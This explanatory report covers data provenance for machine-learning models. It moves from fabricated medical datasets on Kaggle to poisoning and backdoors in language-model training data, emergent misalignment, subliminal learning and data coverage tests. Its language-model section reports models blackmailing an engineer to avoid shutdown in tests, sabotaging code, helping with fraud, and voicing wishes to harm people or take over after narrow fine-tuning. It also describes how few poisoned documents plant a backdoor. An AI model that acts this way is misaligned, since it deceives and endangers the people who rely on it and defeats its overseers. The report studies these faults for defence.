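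The evidence of clinical use is thin. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes one article that said a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another that claimed its model had diagnosed a stroke, and a third whose authors said they were deploying their model in a local heart clinic. If these are the three models in the count, the evidence consists of the developers' own statements, which don't show how many patients were affected.

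The review articles may matter more, because they make the data look better supported than they are. Adrian Barnett, a statistician and co-author of the study, told Retraction Watch that there is "a kind of laundering effect", since few readers of a review go back to the original data. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a review, included ten studies that used Kaggle data, three that used electronic health records and two that used disease registries. If several of the ten used the same file, their results do not independently confirm one another.

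### Nine items and a score of zero

Gibson and colleagues assessed the two sets with nine items from TRIPOD+AI, a checklist of what researchers should report about a clinical prediction model. Both sets scored 0 out of 9, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university where three of the four authors work. The fourth, Gary Collins, led the development of the checklist. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, list 27 items with 52 subitems in all. These are some of the ones that concern the origin of data:

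| What researchers should report | What a user of stroke data could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The source, such as a trial, a registry or routine care, and how representative it is | Whether the rows describe hospital patients or the general public |
| The dates of collection and follow-up | Whether treatment has changed since |
| The setting, and the number and location of centres | Whom to ask for confirmation |
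| The criteria for including people | Who is missing from the data |
| How and when the outcome was assessed, and over what period | Whether a scan confirmed the stroke |
| How and when each predictor was measured | Whether the measurement came before the stroke |
| Ethical approval and consent | Whether anyone had permission to share the records |

*Stroke Prediction Dataset Practice* describes Kaggle's "Stroke Prediction Dataset" as 5,110 rows with 12 columns, including age, average glucose level, smoking status and whether the patient "had a stroke". No column gives a date, so the columns don't show whether smoking status was recorded before or after the stroke. If it was recorded after, some of the former smokers may have quit because of the stroke, and a model would treat a consequence of stroke as a warning sign.

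Without dates or a known population, nobody can correct a risk estimate either. Suppose 5 percent of the rows are strokes and a calculator gives a user a risk of 20 percent, which is odds of 0.25. If only 0.5 percent of its real users will have a stroke in the period that matters, and nothing else differs, the correct odds are

0.25 × (0.005/0.995) / (0.05/0.95) ≈ 0.024,

or a risk of about 2.3 percent. The developer can't make this correction without knowing what period the 5 percent refers to.

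A score of 0 shows that the data are undocumented, not that they are false. Collins and colleagues say that the checklist is not a tool for appraising quality. Real records can lack documentation, and a forger can invent a hospital and a date. Gibson and colleagues therefore conclude that the authenticity of the two datasets cannot be verified and that nobody should use them for research or practice.

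### Why held-out data cannot reveal the fault

If the origin of a data set is unknown, the rows held out for testing are as doubtful as the rest. Let Q be whatever produced the rows, whether a hospital's records or someone's script, and let P be the patients for whom doctors will use the model f. The average loss R in use is then

R_P(f) = R_Q(f) + [R_P(f) − R_Q(f)].

The held-out rows give an estimate of R_Q(f), but they contain no information about the difference in brackets.

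Suppose someone writes a script that marks a row as a stroke if the age is over 65 and the glucose level is over 180, and then reverses 5 percent of the labels at random. A model that learns this rule is right for 95 percent of the held-out rows. With 1,000 test rows the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, and with 100,000 it is 0.14. The larger test measures more precisely how well the model recovered the script, but neither test shows whether the model can predict a stroke. Trying twenty algorithms and publishing the best one doesn't help, because that only selects the model that best recovered the script.

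Duplicates make the score even less reliable. *Learning behavior, student engagement, and academic performance in learning analytics* used a Kaggle dataset on students, also of unverified origin, that went from 14,003 records to 12,469 unique ones after cleaning. If each of the 1,534 removed rows was the second copy of a different row, 22 percent of the original rows had a duplicate. In a random split of the original data with 80 percent for training, about 18 percent of the test rows would then also be in the training set.

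Testing on patients from a known hospital, as in the external tests of the chest X-ray models, would measure R_P(f) for that hospital, unlike testing on another downloaded dataset of unknown origin.

### Retractions, and continued use

Gibson and colleagues posted a preprint of their study in February 2026. They also raised their concerns on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. Naeem Ramzan, the corresponding author of one of the stroke papers, replied there by citing 25 other articles that had used the same data. *Scientific Reports* retracted his paper in April. According to the *Retraction Note* to Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), the authors could not provide further information about the data's provenance or accuracy. All five disagreed with the retraction. The journal gave the same reason in the *Retraction Note* to El-Geneedy, Moustafa and colleagues (2026). Two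 of those authors agreed with the retraction and three did not.

Like a safety assessor, the editors expected the people who had used the data to show where it came from. They didn't have to prove that it was fabricated. By 10 July, journals had retracted seven of the articles based on the two datasets, or about one in 18.

The tabular stroke dataset remained online. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* reports that in early July, researchers defended their use of it in a new preprint because it was "widely adopted", citing a count of more than 100 articles that they had taken from the study warning against the dataset.

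In December 2025, *Scientific Reports* published a model meant to detect strokes from drooping faces. One of its two data sources was a Kaggle folder that supposedly contained 1,024 images of "different patients". In it, Barnett and Gibson found repeated pictures of Sylvester Stallone, George Clooney and Angelina Jolie, as well as many people with Bell's palsy, a disorder of the facial nerve that also makes one side of the face droop. A model trained on these labels learns to classify Bell's palsy as a stroke, but a useful tool would have to distinguish the two.

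Barnett first told Kaggle that the images were scientific nonsense, without success. He then matched four of them to a paper in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*. The journal made a copyright complaint, and by July Kaggle had removed the set. The page now shows only an error message, with no explanation for people who had already downloaded the images. *Scientific Reports* retracted its paper on 29 June.

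Kaggle says it relies on its users to report where data come from. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that synthetic data are "entirely legitimate" on the site, but that people should use them to develop and compare methods, not as the main evidence in medicine. The spokesperson said the two tabular sets don't violate the site's terms of service, so they stay. This is a reasonable description of what a general data-sharing site can promise, but it leaves every user to check the origin of the data, which some do. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* used 1,000 records from a public repository, stated that it could not confirm whether they came from real patients, and therefore treated them only as a benchmark for methods.

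It is unclear how common the problem is. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that Kaggle supplied about 30.5 percent of the data sources in 213 studies, but many data sets on the site may have a sound origin. An earlier case involved photographs of children that someone had collected from autism-related websites. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) reports that more than 90 papers had used them by December 2025. Barnett's team is now planning to audit 100 Kaggle data sets to find out whether the bad ones it came across are exceptions.

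### How to check where data came from

A provenance check follows the data back to the people or instruments that produced them. It has four parts:

1. **Collection records.** The team asks the named hospital or registry to confirm that it collected the data, when, and from whom. A name in the description is not enough.
2. **Consent.** The team obtains the ethics approval and the terms under which patients agreed to share their records. For images, a reverse image search can reveal an earlier publication. Several of the pictures from the dental journal appear to show a minor, whose consent did not extend to a stroke data set.
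3. **Transformation history.** A log lists every deletion, merger, conversion and filled-in value, so that another engineer can rebuild the final file from the original records.
4. **Version hashes.** A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short string of characters. Changing a single glucose value produces a different string, so a matching hash shows that two teams have the same file.

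For Kaggle data without a permanent version number, *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* advises users to keep the downloaded file and record the date, licence and hash. That would also preserve the evidence if the site later deletes the page. However, a hash can only show that a file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash, not whether the data was fabricated before then.

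### Statistical signs of fabrication

If the records are missing, the numbers themselves may still give a fabrication away. Gibson and colleagues found thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values, according to Retraction Watch. Each of the usual signs also has innocent explanations:

| Sign | How to check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Count rows that match in every column except the patient number | Coarse measurements, or two merged copies of one file |
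| Too few missing values | Compare with records from a similar clinic | Someone deleted incomplete rows or filled the gaps |
| Impossible values | Check each range, and combinations such as a former smoker aged two | Typing errors, or a code such as 999 for "unknown" |
| Unnatural distributions | Look at final digits, sharp cut-offs and relations between columns | Rounding by the instrument, or rules about who could take part |

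Thousands of duplicate rows are strong evidence of a problem in a small file with precise measurements, but weak evidence in a large file with rounded ones. If two random patients match in every column with probability q, a file of n rows should contain about q × n × (n − 1)/2 matching pairs by chance. Rounding the measurements raises q. Even with q at one in a million, 5,110 rows give about 13 pairs and 100,000 rows give about 5,000.

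If a clinic fails to record 2 percent of the values in each of ten columns, independently, then about 18 percent of the rows (1 − 0.98¹⁰) will have at least one missing value. If a file has almost no missing values, the reason should be recorded in its transformation history.

Relations between columns are harder to reproduce by accident. A simple script may generate body weight and blood glucose independently, although they are related in real patients. In 5,110 rows, the correlation between two unrelated columns will usually lie within 0.03 of zero, so if a correlation of 0.2 is expected, its absence would be easy to notice.

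A data set can pass all these checks without being authentic. Software that has learned from real records can generate rows with realistic gaps and correlations, and someone who deliberately tampers with data has good reason to make it look natural.

### What documentation cannot prove

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 that every data set should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. In it, the creators explain why they made the data set, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what uses it suits, how they distribute it, and who maintains it. A datasheet for the stroke data would have to state what one row represents and whom to contact about an error.

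The answers on a datasheet are still only claims. Several of the 125 studies named an origin for the stroke data, but the origins differed: clinics in Bangladesh, "prestigious healthcare organizations", clinical volunteers, and electronic health records from the consulting firm McKinsey. Any of these could have been entered on a datasheet. Someone independent has to confirm the answer. The Manitoba Centre for Health Policy in Canada employs full-time staff to validate data before adding them to its database. Dominy reports a proposal to extend this idea to a register of data sets certified by third parties, which journals would require authors to use. The proposal includes storing the data with blockchain technology, which, like a hash, could only protect them from later changes.

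A dataset with a well-documented origin can still lack what an engineer needs. A panel of 33 experts developed TRAM-AI, a 14-item checklist published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, to test whether public medical imaging sets are usable in practice. *New Checklist Finds Public Imaging Datasets Often Unusable* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial of the checklist on ten sets. Nine were in trusted repositories and linked each image to a patient, but only three had standard keys for dividing the data into training and test sets, and only one let users check automatically that the files were intact. Because the trial covered only ten sets, the true share with standard keys could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

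Documentation also becomes outdated. *In the Picture* (2025) points out that researchers often discover biases, misleading correlations and useful extra labels only after a medical imaging dataset has been published, as happened with the chest drains. It proposes a continuously updated review to collect these findings.

Data of known origin can also be misused. Retraction Watch's *When open data are misused* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a neuroscience journal asked Dorothy Bishop to review a paper, and she could tell from the abstract that it used brain scans she had published four years earlier. Because the data had a known author, the journal could at least send the paper to someone who knew what conclusions the data could support.

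## Language models: poisoned, harmful and seemingly harmless training text

Nobody can search the text behind a language model for duplicates the way a few researchers could search the stroke and diabetes files. These models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. In pretraining they learn from an enormous collection of text, much of it copied from the public web. In later stages, called fine-tuning or post-training, they learn from much smaller sets of chosen examples. By a common rule of thumb, a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small today, needs about 260 billion tokens. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 6,500 working years to read them.

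Language models also have open-ended uses. The same model may answer a question about vaccines, write Python code and operate a company's email account, so nobody can list its operating conditions the way engineers listed altitudes and speeds for VerticalCAS. Developers can still try to qualify the data for a narrower claim, for example that the model has not learned a particular dangerous subject or has no hidden behaviour. Even these claims are hard to support by examining the text.

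### Two thousand false articles

In an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber, Oermann and colleagues at the New York hospital system NYU Langone placed AI-written medical misinformation in the Pile, a public data set that many developers have used for pretraining. The team generated 150,000 false articles in 24 hours, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. In one test, the team replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent, with 2,000 articles containing vaccine misinformation. The resulting model produced 4.8 percent more harmful content.

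The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, as the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* also reports. This is probably because a good average can hide poor performance on a subgroup, as it did with the untreated collapsed lungs. Suppose a medical exam has 1,000 questions, ten of them about vaccines, and the poisoned model gets three more of those ten wrong than a clean model does. Its score falls by 0.3 percentage points, well within the margin of error of about 2.5 points at a score of 80 percent.

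The team's countermeasure checks the model's answers instead of its training data. Software compares each medical statement with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between, for example, drugs and diseases. In a simulation, it caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content, and about four in five of its alarms were correct. The method works only for facts in the database, so it would not help with insecure code or a hidden instruction.

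### 250 documents at every size

A poisoner can also try to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data and checked whether the trained models produced gibberish after the trigger.

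The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share in two other tests, one training a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German and the other fine-tuning a chat model to comply with harmful requests. In the fine-tuning test, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

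This undermines any quality threshold that developers state as a percentage. Suppose a data requirement allows at most 0.001 percent of the tokens to be corrupt. The poisoned documents had 1,680 tokens on average, so the requirement would allow these numbers of them:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents allowed | Share that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 71 | 0.0035% |
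| 2 billion | 40 billion | 238 | 0.00105% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 833 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 1,548 | 0.00016% |

A limit that protects the smallest model still allows six times as many poisoned documents as an attacker needs to backdoor the largest. A requirement against backdoors therefore has to limit the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

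Checking such a requirement by sampling is impractical. If the 260 billion tokens come in documents of 1,000 tokens each, there are 260 million documents. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to read about 3.1 million of them for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 250. At a minute each, that would take 26 working years, and the other 249 would probably still be in the data. If an automatic filter catches 80 percent of the poisoned documents, an attacker who places 1,000 still has 200 left, which may or may not be enough for the attack to work, and one who places 10,000 has 2,000 left. Developers would also need to limit how much text any one source can contribute, but an attacker can use many sources.

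The result covers only simple behaviours. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for the largest models, which are trained on trillions of tokens.

The percentage of corrupt training text is still useful for estimating general damage to a model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how much worse a model predicts clean text when a share ε of its training tokens is corrupt. The relative loss is approximately C × ε^a, where the exponent a depends on the model's size and how long it has trained. A developer can use this relation to set limits on spelling errors or scrambled pages. It gives no protection against a backdoor, because a backdoor leaves predictions on clean text almost unchanged.

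### How much poison survives later training

Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. They did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training, in which developers turn a text predictor into a helpful and harmless assistant.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied text planted in public discussions to make models favour one of two competing names, and found that instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning, removed most of the effect. In a model with 65 million parameters, trained on data with 0.1 percent poisoned tokens, the planted preference rose by 18.6 percentage points in pretraining, and 7.4 points, about 40 percent of the effect, remained after instruction tuning. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15 percent remained.

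Post-training can also bring out a backdoor that earlier tests missed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1 percent of the data for a model with 4 billion parameters, to make it misbehave as an agent. When the model had 32 attempts at each test case, the backdoor worked at least once in 0.2 percent of cases right after pretraining and in 20 to 24 percent after the later training stages. A plausible explanation is that a freshly pretrained model cannot yet carry out an agent's tasks, harmful or otherwise. The result comes from a single training run with about 240 times as many poisoned tokens as the 250 documents contain. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a rate of 22.5 percent over 32 attempts would mean only about 0.8 percent per attempt, but that is still serious for an agent that acts thousands of times a day.

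A clean result after pretraining is therefore weak evidence about the finished product.

### Removing a subject before training

Developers know in advance which subjects they don't want a model to master, so they can search for those. In O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), *Deep Ignorance*, the subject was biology that could help someone to make a biological weapon. The filter has two stages:

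1. **A word list.** A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. Software let through every training document with fewer than two of these terms, which was 91.58 percent of the pretraining documents.
2. **A classifier.** A small language model, which the team had trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read the rest and estimated whether each one was dangerous.

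Running both stages took less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train the model. The team pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. The strongest filter used the word list alone and discarded everything it flagged. A weaker version added the classifier in the final phase of training, which cut the share of documents discarded in that phase from 9.36 to 4.96 percent. The classifier therefore rated nearly half of the documents flagged by the word list in that phase as harmless.

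The filtered models lost most of the targeted knowledge. They did no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer separately, and somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions. The team found no decline in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. Always choosing the longest of the four answers would have scored 46 percent on the original test of the targeted knowledge, so the team first removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

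The effect also survived attempts to undo it. Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it, and a few hundred steps were typically enough to defeat earlier safeguards. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the subject that had been filtered out. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of dangerous text.

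Filtering fails when the information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, because they could still read and understand text. A model with a search tool can fetch such text itself. Adding circuit breaking made the models less able to answer from the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a prompt that contained the information.

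The experiment supports a narrow claim about one subject, and it measures factual knowledge as a stand-in for the ability to cause harm. It also depends on the subject having a recognisable vocabulary, which a poisoned document may lack. A safety assessor would need to know exactly what a developer removed from its pretraining data and how it checked the result. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none had published these details.

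Filtering also takes knowledge away from legitimate users such as vaccine researchers. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described an alternative in which developers confine such knowledge to separate modules of the model and switch those modules on only for some users.

### Narrow data, broad misbehaviour

In an experiment published in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. A filter for dangerous subjects would have passed this data. After the fine-tuning, the model's answers to questions unrelated to programming sometimes included statements about wanting to harm people or take over the world. The team called this emergent misalignment.

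The misaligned share was 20 percent on eight questions that the team had selected because they produced interesting behaviour. It was 6 percent on 48 questions fixed beforehand, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). The flaws in the code seemed to matter less than what the code implied about its writer. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the same answers lost most of their effect when the user had asked for insecure code for teaching, although a later study of other models found that this version still caused some misalignment.

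Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to wrong advice on health, law, cars and other subjects. They explain it by the characters a model learns to imitate in pretraining, some of which are malicious. On their account, imitating a malicious character makes bad advice more likely, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that imitation and brings out the character's other habits too. The team found a pattern of activity inside the model that is typical of toxic speech by unpleasant characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

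A simplified calculation shows how harmless-looking samples could have this effect. Suppose that the model starts with odds of one to a million that it should imitate a malicious programmer rather than an honest one, and that a malicious programmer is twice as likely to write a given piece of flawed code. Each sample doubles the odds, so 20 samples multiply them by 2²⁰, or about a million, and the two programmers become about equally likely. A reviewer who reads one sample sees a common mistake. If the user had asked for flawed code, an honest programmer would be just as likely to write it, and the odds would stay the same. Real training does not follow this rule exactly, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says that the cause is still disputed. Other explanations emphasise the context that the data imply or the training process.

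Correct samples counteract incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in sets of 6,000 and found misalignment once 25 percent of the health answers were wrong, or 75 percent for code. Because the sets were all the same size, the experiment cannot show whether the percentage of wrong answers matters or their number (1,500 for health), so it does not establish that a percentage limit is adequate. At 5 percent, the behavioural test still found no misalignment, but the toxic pattern inside the model was already stronger.

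The effect is also less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models, only two, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, had it in both training runs. Three more had it in one of the two runs. In the affected runs, misalignment appeared late, after the model had mostly learned to write flawed code. Stopping earlier kept an average of 93 percent of the task performance without a statistically significant rise in misalignment. This doesn't prove that there was no rise, and under hostile prompts one early-stopped model behaved much like the fully trained one.

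Other data can prevent or reverse the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) included ordinary chat data when fine-tuning six small models on harmful advice, and only one became clearly misaligned. Wang and colleagues almost completely restored GPT-4o with 35 training steps, each on four correct answers. Filtering the pretraining data seems less effective. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) fine-tuned four models pretrained on different mixes of text about AI, including one filtered mix, and all four became misaligned.

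### Preferences that pass through numbers

A careful reviewer can find the flaw in flawed code, but Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They delete every answer that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning. According to Anthropic's summary of the original study, a misaligned teacher can also pass on misalignment through reasoning that looks well-behaved.

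Cloud and colleagues found reliable transfer only when the teacher and the student came from the same base model. A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows why this matters. Both weights start at 0. The model's output on number tasks is a + b, and its preference for cats is b. Training the teacher to love cats raises b to 1, which also changes its number output to 1. The student starts from the same weights and learns to copy that output by reducing

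(a + b − 1)² / 2.

Both weights affect this error equally, so training raises each to 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's preference for cats, though its training data contained only numbers. In a student from another base model, a third weight might control the preference for cats, and the same training would then leave that preference unchanged.

The general argument has the same form. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student that starts from the same weights and is trained to copy the teacher first moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is ΔᵀJᵀJΔ, the squared length of JΔ, so it cannot be negative. To a first approximation, copying the teacher on any subject therefore either moves the student towards the teacher along Δ or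 doesn't move it along Δ at all.

This explains why a shared base model helps, but it doesn't prove that transfer needs one. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether it does, using small models whose pretraining differed in known ways. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. By chance, this group would rarely have exceeded 5 percent of students.

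| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the pretraining data, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Not even the architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Using a teacher from another model family therefore reduces the risk considerably but does not remove it. Ordinary text may also carry more than numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose.

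Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. Tang and colleagues found it with full training, but in a model with 160 million parameters instead of several billion. The effect also depends on context. One student model in Nief and colleagues' study named wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when the test used the same standing instructions as the training, but in only 12.9 percent without them. A tester who leaves those instructions out could wrongly conclude that no preference had been passed on.

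Checking the samples one by one cannot solve the problem, because the trait need not be in any of them. Tang and colleagues counted how often the teacher used each number, then replaced all the numbers in the training data with random draws at those frequencies. In one family of models, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer remained, and in another 5 to 36 percent. Much of the signal was thus a slight excess of some numbers across 10,000 samples. An engineer could detect that excess by comparing the frequencies with those in data from an unbiased copy of the teacher, but could not tell from the comparison whether the excess conveys a love of cats or something dangerous.

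### Two faults that laboratories traced to their data

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explained why its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175 percent after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later noticed that users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response for everyone else.

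OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage the nerdy style. In 76.2 percent of the audited data sets, this signal scored answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to answers without the nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own answers as training data reinforced it, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins. The company removed the reward and filtered out the creature words, but GPT-5.5 had already started training.

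No single mention of a goblin was an error, so a reviewer checking answers individually would have had no reason to reject one. The investigators succeeded because they could search for the word and because the habit was concentrated in one group of users. A slight tendency to flatter users or to skip safety warnings could spread in the same way and be much harder to count.

In tests using fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to a gap in the safety-training data. Nearly all of it consisted of conversations in which the model could only talk, while the tests let it send emails and use other tools. The data had been adequate for a chatbot, but Anthropic was now building an agent. The team believes that where safety training gave no guidance,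 the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about rogue AI.

Adding unused tools to the safety-training conversations reduced the misbehaviour substantially. The team also tried several sets of new examples on Claude Sonnet 4:

| Examples added | Tokens | Misaligned actions in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The model behaves well in dilemmas like those in the tests | about 30 million | 15% |
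| The same, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| A user faces a dilemma, and the model gives careful advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The model acts correctly in every example in the second and third rows, so a reviewer who checked only its actions would have accepted both sets, even though one was far more effective. For the advice set, the team had Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. Skipping that step raised the rate from about 1 percent to 19 percent.

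The results also show the danger of training data that resemble the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the tests and almost never resorted to blackmail in them, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Its low blackmail rate was therefore not independent evidence of how it would behave outside the tests.

Repairing a fault by adding data doesn't prove that missing data caused the fault. Kutasov and colleagues strengthen their case by showing that behaviour kept improving during later reinforcement learning, which is therefore unlikely to have caused the problem. However, a laboratory was investigating its own product with its own tests. In July 2026, Anthropic published further cases in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code or helped with fraud.

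### Recording, tracing and testing

A provenance record for generated data should name the model that produced each sample, that model's base model and fine-tuning data, and the instructions it received. Kutasov and colleagues, for instance, used extra instructions to generate their better answers and deleted those instructions before training, so nobody could reconstruct them from the samples. If a teacher model later turns out to be misaligned, a developer can use the record to exclude its data, which is especially important when the teacher and student share a base model.

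Testing the teacher cannot fully replace the record. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that expressed a love of bears either at the beginning or at the end. Both groups of teachers developed about the same preference, but those trained on documents with the statement at the beginning passed on much less of it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also supports the emphasis on shared origins. It found that the internal direction behind a trait fits text from the same model more reliably than text from another model.

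Data attribution works backwards from a bad output to the training samples that contributed to it. One method, influence functions, estimates how the loss on an output q would change if training sample z had slightly more weight:

−∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest, and H describes how that direction changes as the weights change. A strongly negative value means the sample made the output more likely. Calculating ∇L(z) for every sample takes roughly as much computation as another pass through the training data, so developers usually search a smaller set of candidates.

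Attribution is most useful when a few samples cause the fault, as when the model repeats a false article. If 6,000 samples each contribute a little, deleting the ten highest-ranked may change nothing. With subliminal learning, the highest-ranked samples would be lists of numbers, and a reviewer could not tell what was wrong with them. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) tries to use attribution to control emergent misalignment in a model with 7 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on wrong advice, the model gave misaligned answers more than 40 percent of the time. The surest check is to delete the suspect samples, train again and see whether the fault disappears, which is affordable for a fine-tuning set but rarely for pretraining.

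Testing the trained model is the most general of these checks because it does not depend on anyone recognising the bad data. Tests can also examine the model's internal activity, where Wang and colleagues found a warning sign before the behaviour changed. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly. In March it released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with deliberately hidden behaviours, to measure how well such audits work.

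A backdoor is much harder to find. If the trigger is one phrase among a billion, a million test prompts, each with a different phrase, have a 0.1 percent chance of including it, so a perfect score is almost no evidence that the backdoor is absent. A developer can add a separate classifier that blocks harmful outputs whatever caused them, but that classifier also learned from data. In April 2026, Anthropic studied how someone could poison such a classifier's training set to create a backdoor that testers would miss if they saw only the classifier's outputs.

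## Stop signs, railway tracks and satellite images: do data measurements predict model failures?

Bin coverage and the divergence measures describe a data set. The aircraft studies that used them did not test whether the networks gave worse advice where data were scarce. Data qualification depends on this link between data and performance. A poor score on a data measure should predict where a trained model will fail, and a good score should predict where it will not. Experiments give some support to the first claim and much less to the second.

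### Snow on stop signs and fog on rails

The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association of safety engineers, published a study by Sahu and Carlan (2024), *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, which proposes a process in four steps:

1. Choose a data measure and name the kind of defect it should reveal.
2. Calculate it, and add test data if the result misses the target.
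3. Run the model on the new data. A drop in performance means that the data are useful for testing.
4. Repeat with another measure.

The measures came from an open-source toolbox. Scenario coverage is pairwise coverage of the labelled conditions, and neuron coverage applies the same idea to patterns of activity inside the network. Perturbation loss is the drop in performance caused by adding noise or weather effects to the images. A runtime monitor withholds images that produce unfamiliar patterns in the network.

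Sahu and Carlan lacked the resources to collect new images, so they edited existing ones. For railway tracks, the score is the overlap between the predicted and labelled areas, averaged over the classes.

| Test images | Stop signs missed | Railway score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.33% | 57.68% |
| With snow | 32.6% | – |
| With snow, after the monitor withheld some | 7.9% | – |
| Altered to produce missing neuron patterns | 98.33% | – |
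| With fog | – | 43.87% |
| With random noise | – | about 5% |

Scenario coverage pointed to snow as a gap in the stop-sign data. The railway images contained 712 of 714 pairs of conditions, but none showed fog. Fog was not on the list of conditions, so its absence did not lower the coverage score.

The models fail in snow and fog, but the results don't show that gaps in the data caused the failures. Sahu and Carlan measured the coverage of test data, whereas a model's weaknesses come from its training. They did not retrain either model on images of the missing weather. Random noise hurt the railway model far more than fog did, so the model may be sensitive to any change in the pixels. A fairer test of the measure would compare the fog images with images that were altered just as much but stayed within the covered conditions.

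### Comparing two data sets with each other

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a measure that doesn't need a list of every possible condition. Set-difference combinatorial coverage is the share of attribute combinations in one data set that are absent from another. If S is the training data, T is data from the intended use, and Sₜ and Tₜ are the combinations of t attribute values in each, the measure is

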